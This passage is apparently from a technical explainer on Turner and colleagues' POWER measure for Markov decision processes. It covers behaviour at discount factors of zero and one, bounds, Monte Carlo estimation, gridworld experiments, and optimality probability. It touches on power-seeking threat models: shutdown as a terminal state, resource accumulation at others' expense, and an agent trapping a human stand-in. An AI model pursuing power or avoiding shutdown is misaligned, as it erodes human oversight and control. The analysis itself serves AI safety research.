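The ranking can change when states differ in mean reward. Suppose state A has a mean reward of 0.9 and leads only to a terminal state with a mean reward of 0.5. State B has a mean reward of 0.1 and leads to a choice between two terminal states with independent uniform rewards. At γ = 0.5 the weight of all future steps together is 1, so the results are

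| State | Mean current reward | Average optimal value | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.67 = 0.77 | 0.67 |

A has the higher average optimal value because of a reward that the agent is collecting anyway. B has more POWER because the agent has a choice there. The two measures disagree only at lower discount factors, since a higher γ also gives the future more weight in average optimal value. A has the higher average optimal value as long as the difference in current reward, 0.8, exceeds γ/(1−γ) times the difference in POWER, 1/6. Above γ ≈ 0.83, B is higher on both measures.

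If power is the ability to influence what happens next, the ranking by POWER is the right one here. But an agent choosing between A and B one step earlier has yet to receive the reward of either, and at γ = 0.5 it does better on average by going to A, even though B has more POWER. The reward on arrival counts toward the POWER of that earlier state, but not toward the POWER of A or B.

Turner and colleagues subtract the current reward because the agent cannot control it, but an agent in a terminal state cannot control its later rewards either, and those remain in the measure. If the terminal state after A had a mean reward of 0.9 instead of 0.5, A's POWER would be 0.9 and would exceed B's, even though A offers no choices. This is harmless under IID reward, because uncontrollable future rewards contribute the same mean everywhere. Under other distributions, it can rank a dead end highest, as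 happened with *candy* when only *candy* carried a reward.

Normalization makes more difference when we compare one state at two discount factors. No entry in a visit distribution decreases as γ increases, so with non-negative rewards the average optimal value never falls, but POWER sometimes does. Between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the average optimal value of *home* rises from 1.11 to 5.79, while its POWER falls from 0.611 to 0.588. Its POWER is higher at the lower discount factor because more of the weight is on the next step, when the agent is sure to get the better reward.

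### Changing the reward scale

The unit and zero point of a reward scale are arbitrary, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number m and then adding a constant b doesn't change which policies are optimal. Turner proves that the same change turns a POWER of P into mP + b. Multiplying every reward by m multiplies both the optimal value and the current reward by m, so POWER is multiplied by m too. Adding b to every reward raises the optimal value by b/(1−γ) and the current reward by b. The difference between them therefore rises by bγ/(1−γ), which the factor (1−γ)/γ turns into b.

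Suppose we replace uniform rewards between 0 and 1 with uniform rewards between −1 and 1, so that m = 2 and b = −1. The POWER of *candy* changes from 0.5 to 0, that of *wait* from 0.667 to 0.333, and that of *start* at γ = 0.9 from 0.734 to 0.468. The order stays the same, but the ratios change. *Wait* has a third more POWER than *candy* on the old scale, while *candy* has zero POWER on the new one. A POWER of zero therefore does not mean that the agent is powerless, and "twice as much POWER" has no meaning unless we fix the zero point. Ratios of differences stay the same. At γ = 0.9, moving from *candy* to *start* gains 1.4 times as much POWER as moving from *candy* to *wait* on both scales.

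This result applies only if all reward functions change by the same m and b. In the earlier example with two equally likely goals, one for the terminal state *left* and one for *right*, each terminal state has a POWER of 0.5. If we multiply only the second goal's rewards by ten, the POWER of *right* becomes 5 and that of *left* stays at 0.5, although an agent with either goal would behave as before. The reward distribution therefore determines how much each goal counts as well as how likely it is, and an agent's behaviour gives no evidence about how much its goal counts.

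### Upper and lower bounds

A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest possible reward or higher than the highest. Proposition 5.4 of Turner and colleagues gives a tighter ceiling:

POWER of s ≤ E[ highest reward of any state ]

No policy can do better than collect the environment's highest reward on every step, so power is at most the expected value of that reward. Power reaches this maximum if the agent can move with certainty to any state in one step and stay there. With n states and uniform IID rewards, the maximum is n/(n+1), which is 5/6, or about 0.833, for the five states in the waiting example. Power at *start* remains below 0.75 because the agent can never stay at *start* or *wait*, however high their rewards.

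Turner also gives a lower bound on power when reward is IID across states, equal to the mean reward of a single state. An agent that ignores its goal gets that much on average, so an agent that plans can't do worse. For continuous reward distributions and γ strictly between 0 and 1, a state's power equals this bound only if the state has a single visit distribution. Terminal states meet that condition, as do states on a fixed circuit that the agent can't leave, however many states the circuit contains.

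A closer ceiling comes from counting the states that the agent could occupy after exactly t steps and pretending that it can always be in the best of them. From *start* there are two such states after one step, *candy* and *wait*, and three on every later step, *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug*. With uniform rewards the bound is

(1−γ) × 2/3 + γ × 3/4 = 2/3 + γ/12

The true POWER is 2/3 + γ²/12. At γ = 0.5 the bound is 0.708 and the POWER is 0.688, and at γ = 0.9 they are 0.742 and 0.734. The bound is higher because it is calculated as if the agent could have candy on one step and chocolate on the next, when an agent that takes the candy can no longer get chocolate or hugs. The bound is exact at *wait*, where the agent makes its only choice immediately and cannot change it later.

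Normalization also limits how much two people's POWER values can differ when they assume different distributions over reward functions. Suppose both assume rewards between 0 and 1, and the probabilities they assign to any set of reward functions differ by at most 0.05. Turner shows that their POWER values for any state then differ by at most 0.05 at every discount factor. Without normalization, their average optimal values could differ by as much as 5 at γ = 0.99.

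If the agent can move with certainty from s to s′ in one step and back again in one step, and all rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c−b)(1−γ). An agent in the state with less POWER can move to the other in one step, which has a weight of 1−γ, and from then on it does as well as an agent that started there. *Home* and its neighbour differ by 0.056 at γ = 0.5, where the limit is 0.5. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.01, however different the two states' options may look over the next few steps.

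## Reading the measure at discount factors of zero and one

The formula for POWER is undefined at discount factors of zero and one. At γ = 0 it divides by zero, and at γ = 1 it multiplies zero by an optimal value that is usually infinite. But in the waiting example, the POWER of *start* is 2/3 + γ²/12, which approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 0 and 3/4 as γ approaches 1. Turner proves that POWER has a limit at both ends in every finite environment with bounded rewards, and uses these limits to define it there. These two values of POWER are the easiest to interpret. At zero, POWER is the best reward the agent can expect on its next step, and at one it is the best average reward the agent can keep up forever, in both cases averaged over its possible goals.

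### Why both limits exist

The limit at zero is simpler than the limit at one, because the expression for POWER is well defined at γ = 0. POWER is the average, over reward functions, of 1−γ times the optimal value of the best next state, and at γ = 0 that optimal value is just the state's reward. But an agent with a discount factor of exactly 0 would have no reason to prefer one action to another, because only the reward of its current state would count. POWER at zero therefore describes an agent with a discount factor just above 0, which cares slightly about the next step and far less about anything later.

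At γ = 1, a proof has to show that the factor 1−γ exactly cancels the growth of the optimal values. Turner's Lemma 5.3 covers both γ = 0 and γ = 1 by showing that POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ, which means that its rate of change is bounded. POWER therefore approaches a single finite value as γ approaches 0 or 1.

The proof starts with one policy and one reward function. The value of each state equals its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, which gives one linear equation per state. Solving these equations shows that each state's value is a rational function of γ, meaning a ratio of two polynomials. The discounted time that the policy spends in each state is also a rational function of γ.

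A rational function can become infinite only where its denominator is zero. The discounted time in a state lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so it is finite below γ = 1 and grows no faster than 1/(1−γ) near 1. The denominator can therefore contain the factor 1−γ at most once, and multiplying by 1−γ cancels it. The remaining denominator is never zero on [0, 1], so the slope of the product is bounded there.

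A cycle of two states shows the cancellation. An agent that starts at a and alternates between a and b makes 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²) discounted visits to a and γ/(1−γ²) to b. Both totals go to infinity as γ approaches 1. But 1−γ² = (1−γ)(1+γ), so multiplying by 1−γ leaves 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ). The slopes of these expressions are at most 1 in absolute value for γ between 0 and 1, and both expressions equal 1/2 at γ = 1.

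There are finitely many policies and states, and rewards are bounded, so some number L limits the slope of the normalized value for every policy and reward function. If γ changes by 0.01, no policy's normalized value changes by more than 0.01 × L. The best policy's value can't change by more than that either, even if a different policy becomes the best. POWER is the average of this best value over reward functions, so the same limit applies to it, which completes the proof.

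The lemma allows L to be large. For example, at the entrance to a corridor of 1,000 steps that ends in a choice among 100 terminal states with uniform rewards, POWER approaches 0.990 as γ approaches 1, but it is still 0.50002 at γ = 0.99. Most of the rise occurs when γ is above 0.999. How close γ must be to 1 for POWER to be near its limit therefore depends on the environment.

### The next-step reading at zero

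Setting γ = 0 in the next-state form gives

POWER of s at zero = average over R of { max over actions of E[ R(next state) ] }

At a discount factor of zero, if moves are deterministic and rewards are IID, POWER depends only on the number of distinct next states. With n next states and rewards uniform on [0, 1], it is n/(n+1). Two actions that lead to the same state count once, and the current state counts as a next state if the agent can stay there. A dead end counts as much as a state that leads to many others.

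In *Summary of the sequence*, Harris reports experiments with POWER on small grids, where the agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. On a three-by-three grid, the agent has five possible next cells at the centre, four in the middle of an edge and three in a corner, for which the formula gives 0.833, 0.800 and 0.750. Harris also computed POWER in a maze for a short-sighted agent. POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was roughly equal at all junctions, wherever they were in the maze. The formula predicts this pattern, with 0.800 at a three-way junction, 0.750 in a corridor and 0.667 at a dead end.

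At a discount factor of zero, only the next step counts, so POWER depends on how much time a step represents. If a seated person can choose among ten doors in one step, POWER at zero is 0.909. A more detailed model of the same situation might make standing up a separate step before the choice. If the person has to stand up in that model, standing is the only next state, and POWER at zero is 0.5.

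Random transitions reduce POWER at zero because the agent has to choose between averages of rewards. Suppose an agent on ice can aim for either of two states but slips into the other with probability 0.1. By aiming for the better state, it gets 0.9 times the higher reward plus 0.1 times the lower one. With uniform rewards these average 2/3 and 1/3, so POWER at zero is 0.633, compared with 0.667 if the agent never slips. POWER at zero falls to 0.5 if the agent's actions don't affect where it lands, whether it is equally likely to land in either of two states or in any of 100.

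An action with a random outcome can still raise POWER if the agent doesn't have to give up an action with a certain outcome to get it. Suppose an agent that can choose between two certain next states gains a third action, a coin toss between two further states. Its POWER at a discount factor of zero rises from 0.667 to 0.729. A third certain next state would have raised it to 0.750, so the coin toss adds less than one certain state would, even though it can lead to two.

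### The long-run reading at one

Naik (2024), in *Demystifying Discounting*, explains how discounted value is related to average reward. The discounted value of a policy splits into three parts:

discounted value = average reward/(1−γ) + differential value + error

The differential value is the total by which the agent's rewards from a given starting state exceed or fall short of the long-run average. It is finite and doesn't depend on γ, and the error goes to zero as γ approaches 1. If we multiply the equation by 1−γ, the first term becomes the average reward, and the other two terms go to zero as γ approaches 1.

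Naik's example is a loop of three states that gives a reward of 3 once per lap, so the average reward is 1 per step. If the whole reward comes from one state, an agent that starts there has a discounted value of 11.07 at γ = 0.9, and an agent that starts at the following state has 8.97. At γ = 0.99 the values are 101.0 and 99.0. The better starting point adds about 2 in both cases, but this is a smaller fraction of the larger totals. Multiplying by 1−γ gives 1.107 and 0.897 at γ = 0.9, and 1.010 and 0.990 at γ = 0.99.

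A policy's average reward depends on the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. A recurrent state distribution lists these shares. It is the limit of a visit distribution multiplied by 1−γ, as γ approaches 1. Its entries are never negative and add up to 1. For an agent that leaves x in the first example, the visit distribution's entries for x, y and z after multiplying by 1−γ are 1−γ, γ(1−γ) and γ², which approach 0, 0 and 1. The shares for x and y are 0 because the agent visits each of them only once.

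POWER at one is then

POWER of s at one = average over R of { max over recurrent state distributions d available at s of [ d(s₁)R(s₁) + d(s₂)R(s₂) + … ] }

This is the same kind of expected maximum as before, with long-run shares in place of discounted time.

An agent with a high discount factor will usually follow a policy that also maximizes long-run average reward. Naik cites a theorem David Blackwell published in 1962, which states that in any finite decision process there is a discount factor beyond which every optimal policy also maximizes average reward. That threshold depends on the reward function. In the waiting example, suppose that *wait* has a reward of 0, *candy* 0.89 and the better of *chocolate* and *hug* 0.9. Waiting has the better long-run average, but it is optimal only above γ ≈ 0.989. The threshold gets closer to 1 as the difference between those last two rewards shrinks,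 so no discount factor below 1 is high enough for every reward function. This doesn't affect the limit as γ approaches 1, because reward functions with thresholds above γ become rarer as γ rises, and their rewards stay within the same bounds.

### Patterns of long-run occupation

Each state an agent can reach counts as a separate outcome when those states are terminal, but not in general, as *home* and its neighbour show. The table gives the POWER of *home* with uniform rewards under three rules of movement. It leaves out patterns that are never strictly the best.

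| What the agent can do | Long-run patterns | POWER at zero | POWER at one |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must alternate between the two states | Half its time at each | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It can stay at *home* but not at the neighbour | All at *home*, or half at each | 0.667 | 0.583 |
| It can stay at either | All at *home*, or all at the neighbour | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The agent can visit the neighbour infinitely often in every row. But under the first two rules it can never spend more than half its time there, so it can't take full advantage of a high reward at the neighbour. POWER at a discount factor of one depends on how the agent can divide its time between states over the long run.

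A good reward raises the average even less in a longer cycle. Long-run POWER is 0.667 for a choice between two terminal states, 0.617 for a choice between two separate two-state cycles, and about 0.516 for a choice between two separate 100-state cycles. The average of 100 independent rewards is nearly always close to 1/2, so it hardly matters which cycle the agent picks. A person choosing between two very different yearly routines would therefore seem to have almost no long-run power, but this result comes from the IID assumption. If the rewards within each routine tended to be high or low together, the choice would matter much more.

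Under IID reward, a state with only one long-run pattern has POWER equal to the mean reward at a discount factor of one. Turner only conjectures that every other state has a higher value, but this is easy to show for continuous IID rewards. The difference in average reward between two distinct patterns has a mean of zero but isn't always zero, so each pattern has a higher average reward than the other for some reward functions. Choosing the better pattern for each reward function therefore gives a higher mean than always following the same one. The same argument works at a discount factor of zero, with next-step probabilities in place of long-run shares.

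Turner's Proposition 6.12 compares two states, A and B, as Proposition 6.6 does, but uses recurrent state distributions instead of visit distributions. If swapping some pairs of states turns every recurrent state distribution of B, except any that are never strictly the best, into one of A's, then A has at least as much POWER as B at γ = 1 for most reward distributions. If A also has a recurrent state distribution that is strictly best for some reward function and matches none of B's, then the reverse claim fails and A has strictly more POWER under every continuous IID distribution.

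Unlike Proposition 6.6, this one covers *wait* and *candy*, because the single step that the agent spends at *wait* no longer counts.

The proposition doesn't apply when the patterns have different shapes. No swap can turn a terminal state, where the agent spends all its time, into a cycle, where it splits its time between two states. To compare a choice between two terminal states with a choice among three separate two-state cycles, we have to calculate the measure for each. With uniform rewards, it is 0.667 for the terminal states and 0.675 for the cycles.

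### States that rank differently at the two ends

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates the difference between short-term and long-term POWER with a deal between two roommates. One chooses today's ice cream shop, and the other decides where they will both live next year. The first gains POWER at discount factors near 0, and the second gains it at discount factors near 1.

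For a numerical example of the same contrast, suppose the agent can move directly from state A to any of ten terminal states. From state B, it must spend one step in a hall before choosing among 100 terminal states. From state C, it can move to any of 100 rooms, but every room leads only to the same terminal state. All rewards are independent and uniform.

| State | Distinct next states | POWER at zero | Terminal states within reach | POWER at one |
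|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.909 | 10 | 0.909 |
| B | 1 | 0.500 | 100 | 0.990 |
| C | 100 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.500 |

At a discount factor of zero, C has the most POWER and B the least. At one, B has the most and C the least. An agent at C has a wide choice that lasts for a single step, while an agent at B has no choice at first and then a wide choice with permanent results. Which state has more power therefore depends on how much the future counts.

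Because POWER is continuous, a state with strictly more POWER than another at a discount factor of zero or one also has more at all discount factors close enough to that end. If two states are tied at the end, their equal limits don't determine which has more POWER nearby. For example, suppose the agent at a state D has to wait one step before choosing among ten terminal states. A and D both have a POWER of 0.909 at one, but A has more at every discount factor below 1, because the agent at D spends one step with an average reward of only 1/2.

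Turner states more generally that the ranking of all states stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The published proof has a gap when two states are tied at the limit. It uses POWER's bounded slope to conclude that the difference between the two states' POWER can change sign only finitely often, but a function with a bounded slope can cross zero infinitely often, in smaller and smaller waves. The claim may still be true.

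### What the limit at one leaves out

The limit at one gives no weight to anything temporary, however long it lasts. An agent that wastes its first thousand steps can have the same long-run average as one that wastes none, and a corridor of any length has no effect on POWER at one. For the choice at the end of a 1,000-step corridor to receive 90% of the weight, γ has to be about 0.9999, which means looking roughly 9,500 steps ahead. Long-run POWER describes agents more patient than that, and few real decisions call for such patience.

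This causes the most trouble when every course of action eventually ends in the same place. Suppose an agent can move to any of 100 states and stay there until an accident sends it to a terminal state called *wreck*. The accident has a probability of 0.001 on each step, whatever the agent does. The agent can expect to spend about a thousand steps in the state it likes best, and its POWER at γ = 0.99 is 0.946. At γ = 1, its POWER is 0.5, the same as if it were already in the wreck. This is because all policies have the same recurrent state distribution, in which the agent spends all its time at *wreck*.

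One of Harris's readers asked whether babies would have more power than adults under this definition, since each decision in life closes off others. Harris agreed that they would, and suggested an experiment in which the agent enters a "death" state after a set number of turns and can never leave it. At γ = 1, that experiment would show no difference between babies and adults, because every life would end in the same terminal state and the years before it would have no weight. Comparing the power of mortal agents therefore requires a discount factor below 1.

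### Moves the agent can undo

In a deterministic environment, no action can increase POWER at a discount factor of one. Before a move, the agent could already reach anything it can sustain afterward, and the extra step doesn't affect its long-run average reward. Turner derives an inequality that extends this result to actions with random outcomes. At γ = 1, it implies that the expected POWER after any action cannot exceed the POWER of the current state.

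A lucky result can still increase long-run POWER. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent either to a dead end or to a hall where it can choose among 99 terminal states. Its long-run POWER is 0.745 before the toss, and afterwards it is 0.5 at the dead end or 0.99 in the hall.

This is at odds with the ordinary idea of gaining power. Someone who was certain to be able to earn a fortune had just as much long-run POWER when they were poor, although we would normally say that earning it made them more powerful. One action can lead to more long-run POWER than another only if the other would give up more of it.

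Therefore, if the agent can get from A to B and from B to A with certainty, the two states have equal POWER at a discount factor of one. When each trip takes a single step, Turner's Proposition 5.5, already given for lower discount factors, limits the difference in their POWER to (1−γ) times the range of rewards, which is 0 at γ = 1.

Long-run POWER is therefore the same in every state of a world where the agent can undo every move. On Harris's grid of nine cells, the agent can reach any cell and stay there, so every cell has a POWER of 9/10 at a discount factor of one, whereas at zero the centre has 0.833 and the corners have 0.750. Long-run POWER differs between states only when the agent can permanently lose access to something. Turner's standard example is shutdown, which the paper represents as a terminal state.

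These limits help in reading Harris's heat map of the maze for a far-sighted agent, where POWER appears to concentrate in a few central cells. Harris notes that such statements concern relative POWER. In the animation, which runs through discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99, the colours show the highest and lowest values within each frame, so a small difference can look as big as a large one. Harris describes a central position at most seven steps from every cell. An agent anywhere in the maze can go there first, so with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, its POWER is at most 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 0.07, below that of the central position. This difference shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, even if the colours still show a bright centre.

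## Estimating the measure in larger environments

Calculating POWER exactly requires listing every policy the agent could follow, and the list quickly becomes too long as environments grow. In a maze of 31 cells with three moves available in each, there are 3³¹ policies, or more than 600 trillion. Finding the optimal values for a single reward function is much easier, because value iteration, a standard algorithm, does it without listing the policies. In larger environments we can therefore estimate POWER by drawing many reward functions at random, solving the decision problem for each one and averaging the results.

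### The sampling procedure

Value iteration starts with an estimated value of 0 for every state. Each sweep replaces every state's estimate with the state's reward plus γ times the highest expected estimate for the next state that any action gives. After k sweeps, a state's estimate is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect over k steps, counting the current one. The estimates get closer to the optimal values with every sweep.

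```
choose a discount factor γ, a number of draws N and a tolerance δ
total[s] = 0 for every state s
repeat N times:
    draw a reward R[s] for every state s
    V[s] = 0 for every state s
    repeat:
        for every state s:
            new[s] = R[s] + γ × max over actions of E[V of next state]
        change = largest |new[s] − V[s]| over all states
        V = new
    until change < δ
    for every state s:
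        total[s] = total[s] + (1−γ)/γ × (V[s] − R[s])
estimated POWER of s = total[s] / N
```

If a draw produces the rewards from the waiting example, then at γ = 0.9 it adds 0.83 to the total for *start*, 0.9 for *wait* and 0.7 for *candy*. Only the line that draws the rewards depends on the reward distribution, so the rest of the program works unchanged when rewards are correlated or come from a list of specific goals. At γ = 0, the last step would divide by zero, so we can average the best expected next reward instead.

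### Sampling error and truncation error

Each draw contributes a weighted average of rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the contribution, and its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. With N draws, the standard error of the estimate, or the typical size of the sampling error, is therefore at most 0.5/√N. For 10,000 draws it is at most 0.005, and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. Reducing the standard error by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many draws.

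Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities, guarantees with 95% probability that after 10,000 draws the estimate for any one state is within 0.014 of the true value. This margin doesn't depend on the size of the environment, but a larger environment has more estimates that could be far off. For 1,000 states at once, the guaranteed margin is 0.023. The error is usually smaller than these margins. With uniform rewards and 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.0029 for a terminal state and 0.0008 for a free choice among ten terminal states.

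Stopping value iteration after finitely many sweeps causes a separate error that more draws don't reduce. After k sweeps, the missing rewards contribute at most γ^k/(1−γ) to the value, which normalization turns into γ^(k−1). Reducing the truncation error in POWER to 0.001 takes about 11 sweeps at γ = 0.5, 67 at γ = 0.9, 690 at γ = 0.99 and 6,900 at γ = 0.999. If rewards are never negative and the values start at 0, this error makes the POWER estimate too low.

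Most programs stop when the values have almost stopped changing, rather than after a fixed number of sweeps. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) stops when the largest change in a sweep is below 0.0005, on a 16-by-16 grid with γ = 0.95. In ordinary value iteration, a last change of δ leaves every value within γδ/(1−γ) of the optimal value. The normalization in POWER multiplies this bound by (1−γ)/γ, which gives δ, so the same rule would keep the truncation error in POWER below 0.0005 at any discount factor.

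A program that multiplies the rewards by 1−γ before it starts needs a much stricter tolerance. At γ = 0.999, its first sweep can't change any value by more than 0.001, so with a tolerance of 0.001 it would stop immediately and report a POWER of 0 for every state.

We can check whether value iteration stopped too early by taking the policy that looks best under the final values and calculating its value exactly, which means solving a system of linear equations with one equation per state. No policy can do better than the optimal value, so if the exact value is clearly higher than the result of value iteration, the program stopped too soon. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) uses the same exact calculation to score an agent's policies during learning, with the optimal value from value iteration as the benchmark.

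### Using the same draws for every state

Value iteration finds the values of all states together, so comparing states on the same reward functions takes no extra computation, and it can make the comparison far more accurate. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ, and this limit also holds for each reward function separately. At γ = 0.99, the difference is therefore at most 0.01 on every draw, and the standard error of its average over 10,000 shared draws is at most 0.0001. With 10,000 separate draws for each state, the standard error could be as high as 0.007, which is close to the 0.01 limit on the difference itself.

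To get this benefit, we have to calculate the standard error from the differences between the two states on each draw, because their separate standard errors don't account for how much their errors cancel. Shared draws can also push all the estimates up or down together, so a map of POWER may rank the states correctly even if its values are all slightly too high or too low. Sharing draws helps less when the states lead to separate outcomes with independent rewards.

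Using the same sampled reward functions at every discount factor also makes sense. Otherwise, a small change in POWER between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 might only be due to the different samples.

### Average reward at a discount factor of one

Value iteration needs more sweeps as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 1 the values usually grow without bound. The value equations for a fixed policy also have no unique solution at γ = 1. To calculate POWER there, we need a method that finds the best long-run average reward directly.

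*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) ranks policies by their average reward, which is the quantity we need, but it assumes the best average is the same from every starting state. If there are several terminal states, the best average depends on where the agent starts. For example, an agent at *candy* can't average more than the candy reward, even if the chocolate reward is higher.

A simple way to allow for this is to run the same sweeps with γ = 1 and divide each state's value by the number of sweeps. This gives the best average reward over that many steps, which approaches the best long-run average from that state as the number of sweeps grows. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of sweeps. For example, if the agent first has to pass through a ten-step corridor, the corridor can shift the average by at most 0.01 after 1,000 sweeps. We then average the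 results over reward functions as before.

### Environments too large to solve

Some environments have so many states or actions that we can't find the optimal policy for even one reward function. We can still train an agent on each sampled reward function and average its performance, but this measures the value the agent achieves rather than the optimal value. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for such agents, which uses the policy the agent would find for each reward function. They point out that some policy would have the reader pick a winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery.

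One example shows that training can reverse a comparison between two states. From the left state, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a first terminal state, one to a second, and an astronomically large number to a third. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the left state has a POWER of 0.667 and the right state 0.750. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it would score 0.667 from the left state but only 0.5 from the right.

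If we measure the rewards that trained agents collect, their average performance can't exceed POWER, apart from sampling error. An agent's estimates of its future reward are less reliable, because choosing the action with the highest estimate favours estimates that are too high.

### Experiments on gridworlds

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, estimated POWER on several grids in 2022 with the help of Simon Suo. They drew rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and solved each reward function by value iteration. The main maze fits in a seven-by-seven square and has 31 open cells. POWER peaked at junctions for the short-sighted agent, which had a discount factor of 0.01, and in a few central cells for the far-sighted one, which had a discount factor of 0.99.

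The weights on future steps explain the difference. Harris compares the central position, which is at most seven steps from every cell, with a junction that has the same number of immediate moves but is at least ten steps from the bottom right corner. If the agent takes k steps to reach the best cell and then stays there, that cell's reward has a total weight of γ^(k−1). At γ = 0.99, this is 0.91 for ten steps and 0.94 for seven, so the central position has an advantage. At γ = 0.01, the weight is a trillionth or less in both cases, and only the neighbouring cells matter.

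At γ = 0.01, POWER is within about 0.003 of its value at γ = 0, which ranges from roughly 0.667 at dead ends to 0.800 at three-way junctions. At γ = 0.99, every cell's POWER is between roughly 0.909 and 0.969, because an agent can go straight to the best cell from anywhere in the maze. POWER is more concentrated for the far-sighted agent in that fewer cells are near the top of the range, but the range is much narrower.

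Harris found the same shift from local junctions to central positions on a larger, 220-cell grid. On his grids, POWER increases with the discount factor because the agent can stay in any cell. It moves on only if the rewards to come are, on a discounted average, at least as good as the one it has, so giving later steps more weight can't lower its score. Harris writes that POWER always increases with the discount factor because optimal value does, but this isn't true in general, since the POWER of *home* falls as γ rises.

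Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents with independent goals in the same maze (simonsdsuo is Suo's username). Agent H, which stands for a human, learns first while agent A moves at random, and A then learns the best response to each of H's policies. At γ = 0.1, H has a POWER of 0.680 when A is next to it in a corridor and 0.653 when A is at a junction. If the agents can't occupy the same cell, A blocks H's way in the corridor, and H's POWER is 0.640 with A in the corridor and 0.651 with A at the junction. The standard error of a difference could be as high as 0.007 with 10,000 separate draws for each state, so we would need to know the number of draws before relying on a gap of 0.011. At γ = 0.99, A has the most POWER where it can trap H in a dead-end corridor, an advantage that becomes visible only somewhere above γ = 0.9.

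Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples and suggest repeating the work with sparser rewards or rewards that follow a power law, in which a few are extremely large. Both would make sampling harder. With the one-in-a-million rewards described earlier, an agent choosing among 100 terminal states has a POWER of about 0.0001, but in 37% of runs, 10,000 draws would contain no reward and the estimate would be 0. Power-law rewards would need a cutoff, because the definition of POWER requires bounded rewards, and the limit on the sampling error grows in proportion to the range of rewards. These experiments could use Harris's code, POWERplay, which LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* page lists under 24 October 2022.

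### Choosing and reporting the discount factor

The discount factor should match the time scale we care about. If we care about roughly the next n steps, we can set γ = 1 − 1/n, so that the discount weights sum to n. With steps of one day, a horizon of a month gives γ ≈ 0.967 and a year gives γ ≈ 0.997. With steps of one hour, a month gives γ ≈ 0.9986. If we changed the step from a day to an hour but kept γ at 0.967, the horizon would shrink from 30 days to 30 hours.

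This assumes that we want to know how good a position is over a certain period. If we want to predict a particular agent's behaviour, we should use that agent's own discount factor, even if we care about a longer period. Similarly, a claim about very patient agents should be checked with a discount factor close to 1. For example, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1, and POWER at γ = 0.9 would provide little evidence about that.

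A study should report POWER at several discount factors, because one state may offer its options sooner while another offers more of them. The discount factors should be spread by horizon, for example 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, because half of the values in an evenly spaced series from 0 to 1 would have horizons shorter than two steps.

Take the earlier states A, with an immediate choice among ten terminal states, and B, with a choice among 100 after one step in a hall. With uniform IID rewards, the results are

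| Discount factor | Horizon in steps | POWER of A | POWER of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.909 | 0.745 | −0.164 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.909 | 0.892 | −0.017 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.941 | +0.032 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.909 | 0.985 | +0.076 |

A report of these results should say that the ranking changes at a horizon of about six steps. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of the difference would be below 0.002 in every row, small enough to establish the order. At γ = 0.835 the true difference is only about 0.0001, so 10,000 draws couldn't establish which state has more POWER.

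Readers also need the reward distribution, the length of a step, the number of draws, the stopping rule and the standard errors of the main differences. A heat map should include the numbers or use one colour scale for all discount factors.

### Signs of error

Several properties of POWER make mistakes easier to find. The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and a discrepancy matters only if it exceeds the numerical error.

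| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| POWER is below 0 or above 1 | A mistake in subtracting the current reward or in rescaling |
| A terminal state's POWER differs from its mean reward | The same, or value iteration stopped too early |
| Under IID reward, a state scores below the mean reward | Value iteration stopped too early, or the policies are not optimal |
| Two states differ by more than 1−γ although the agent can move from each to the other in one step | Wrong transitions, or separate draws for the two states |
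| Under IID reward, the four corners of an open square grid have different POWER | Wrong transitions, or too few draws |
| POWER falls as γ rises, although the agent can stay in every state | Value iteration stopped too early at the higher γ |
| A ranking changes with a new set of draws | The difference is smaller than the sampling error |

Before using a program on a large environment, we should test it on a small one with a known answer. At γ = 0.9, the POWER of *start* in the waiting example is 0.734, and estimates from a single draw have a standard deviation of about 0.18. With 10,000 draws, a correct program should give a result between 0.731 and 0.738 about 95% of the time. A program that doesn't subtract the current reward will give a result close to 0.790, and one that doesn't divide by γ will give a result close to 0.661. Turner and colleagues provide code that computes POWER directly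 for other small deterministic environments with uniform IID rewards.

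## Checking whether more power means more likely to be optimal

The claim behind this research is that agents with very different goals would all choose to gain power. POWER only describes how good a position is, so to support the claim we also need to know whether the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for more reward functions. It often is, but exceptions can occur even in an environment with five states.

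### Optimality probability and POWER-seeking actions

Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action as the probability, over the reward distribution, that some optimal policy takes it:

optimality probability of a at s = P( some policy that is optimal for R takes action a at s )

The probability reflects our uncertainty about the reward function, not randomness in the agent's actions. If we know the reward function exactly, every action has an optimality probability of 0 or 1. When two actions are both optimal for some reward function, that function counts towards both, so the probabilities at a state can add up to more than 1.

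The best action depends on the discount factor γ, so optimality probability does too. For any one reward function, the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 0 or 1. Turner and colleagues extend optimality probability to γ = 0 and γ = 1 by treating the unchanging set near each endpoint as the set of optimal policies there.

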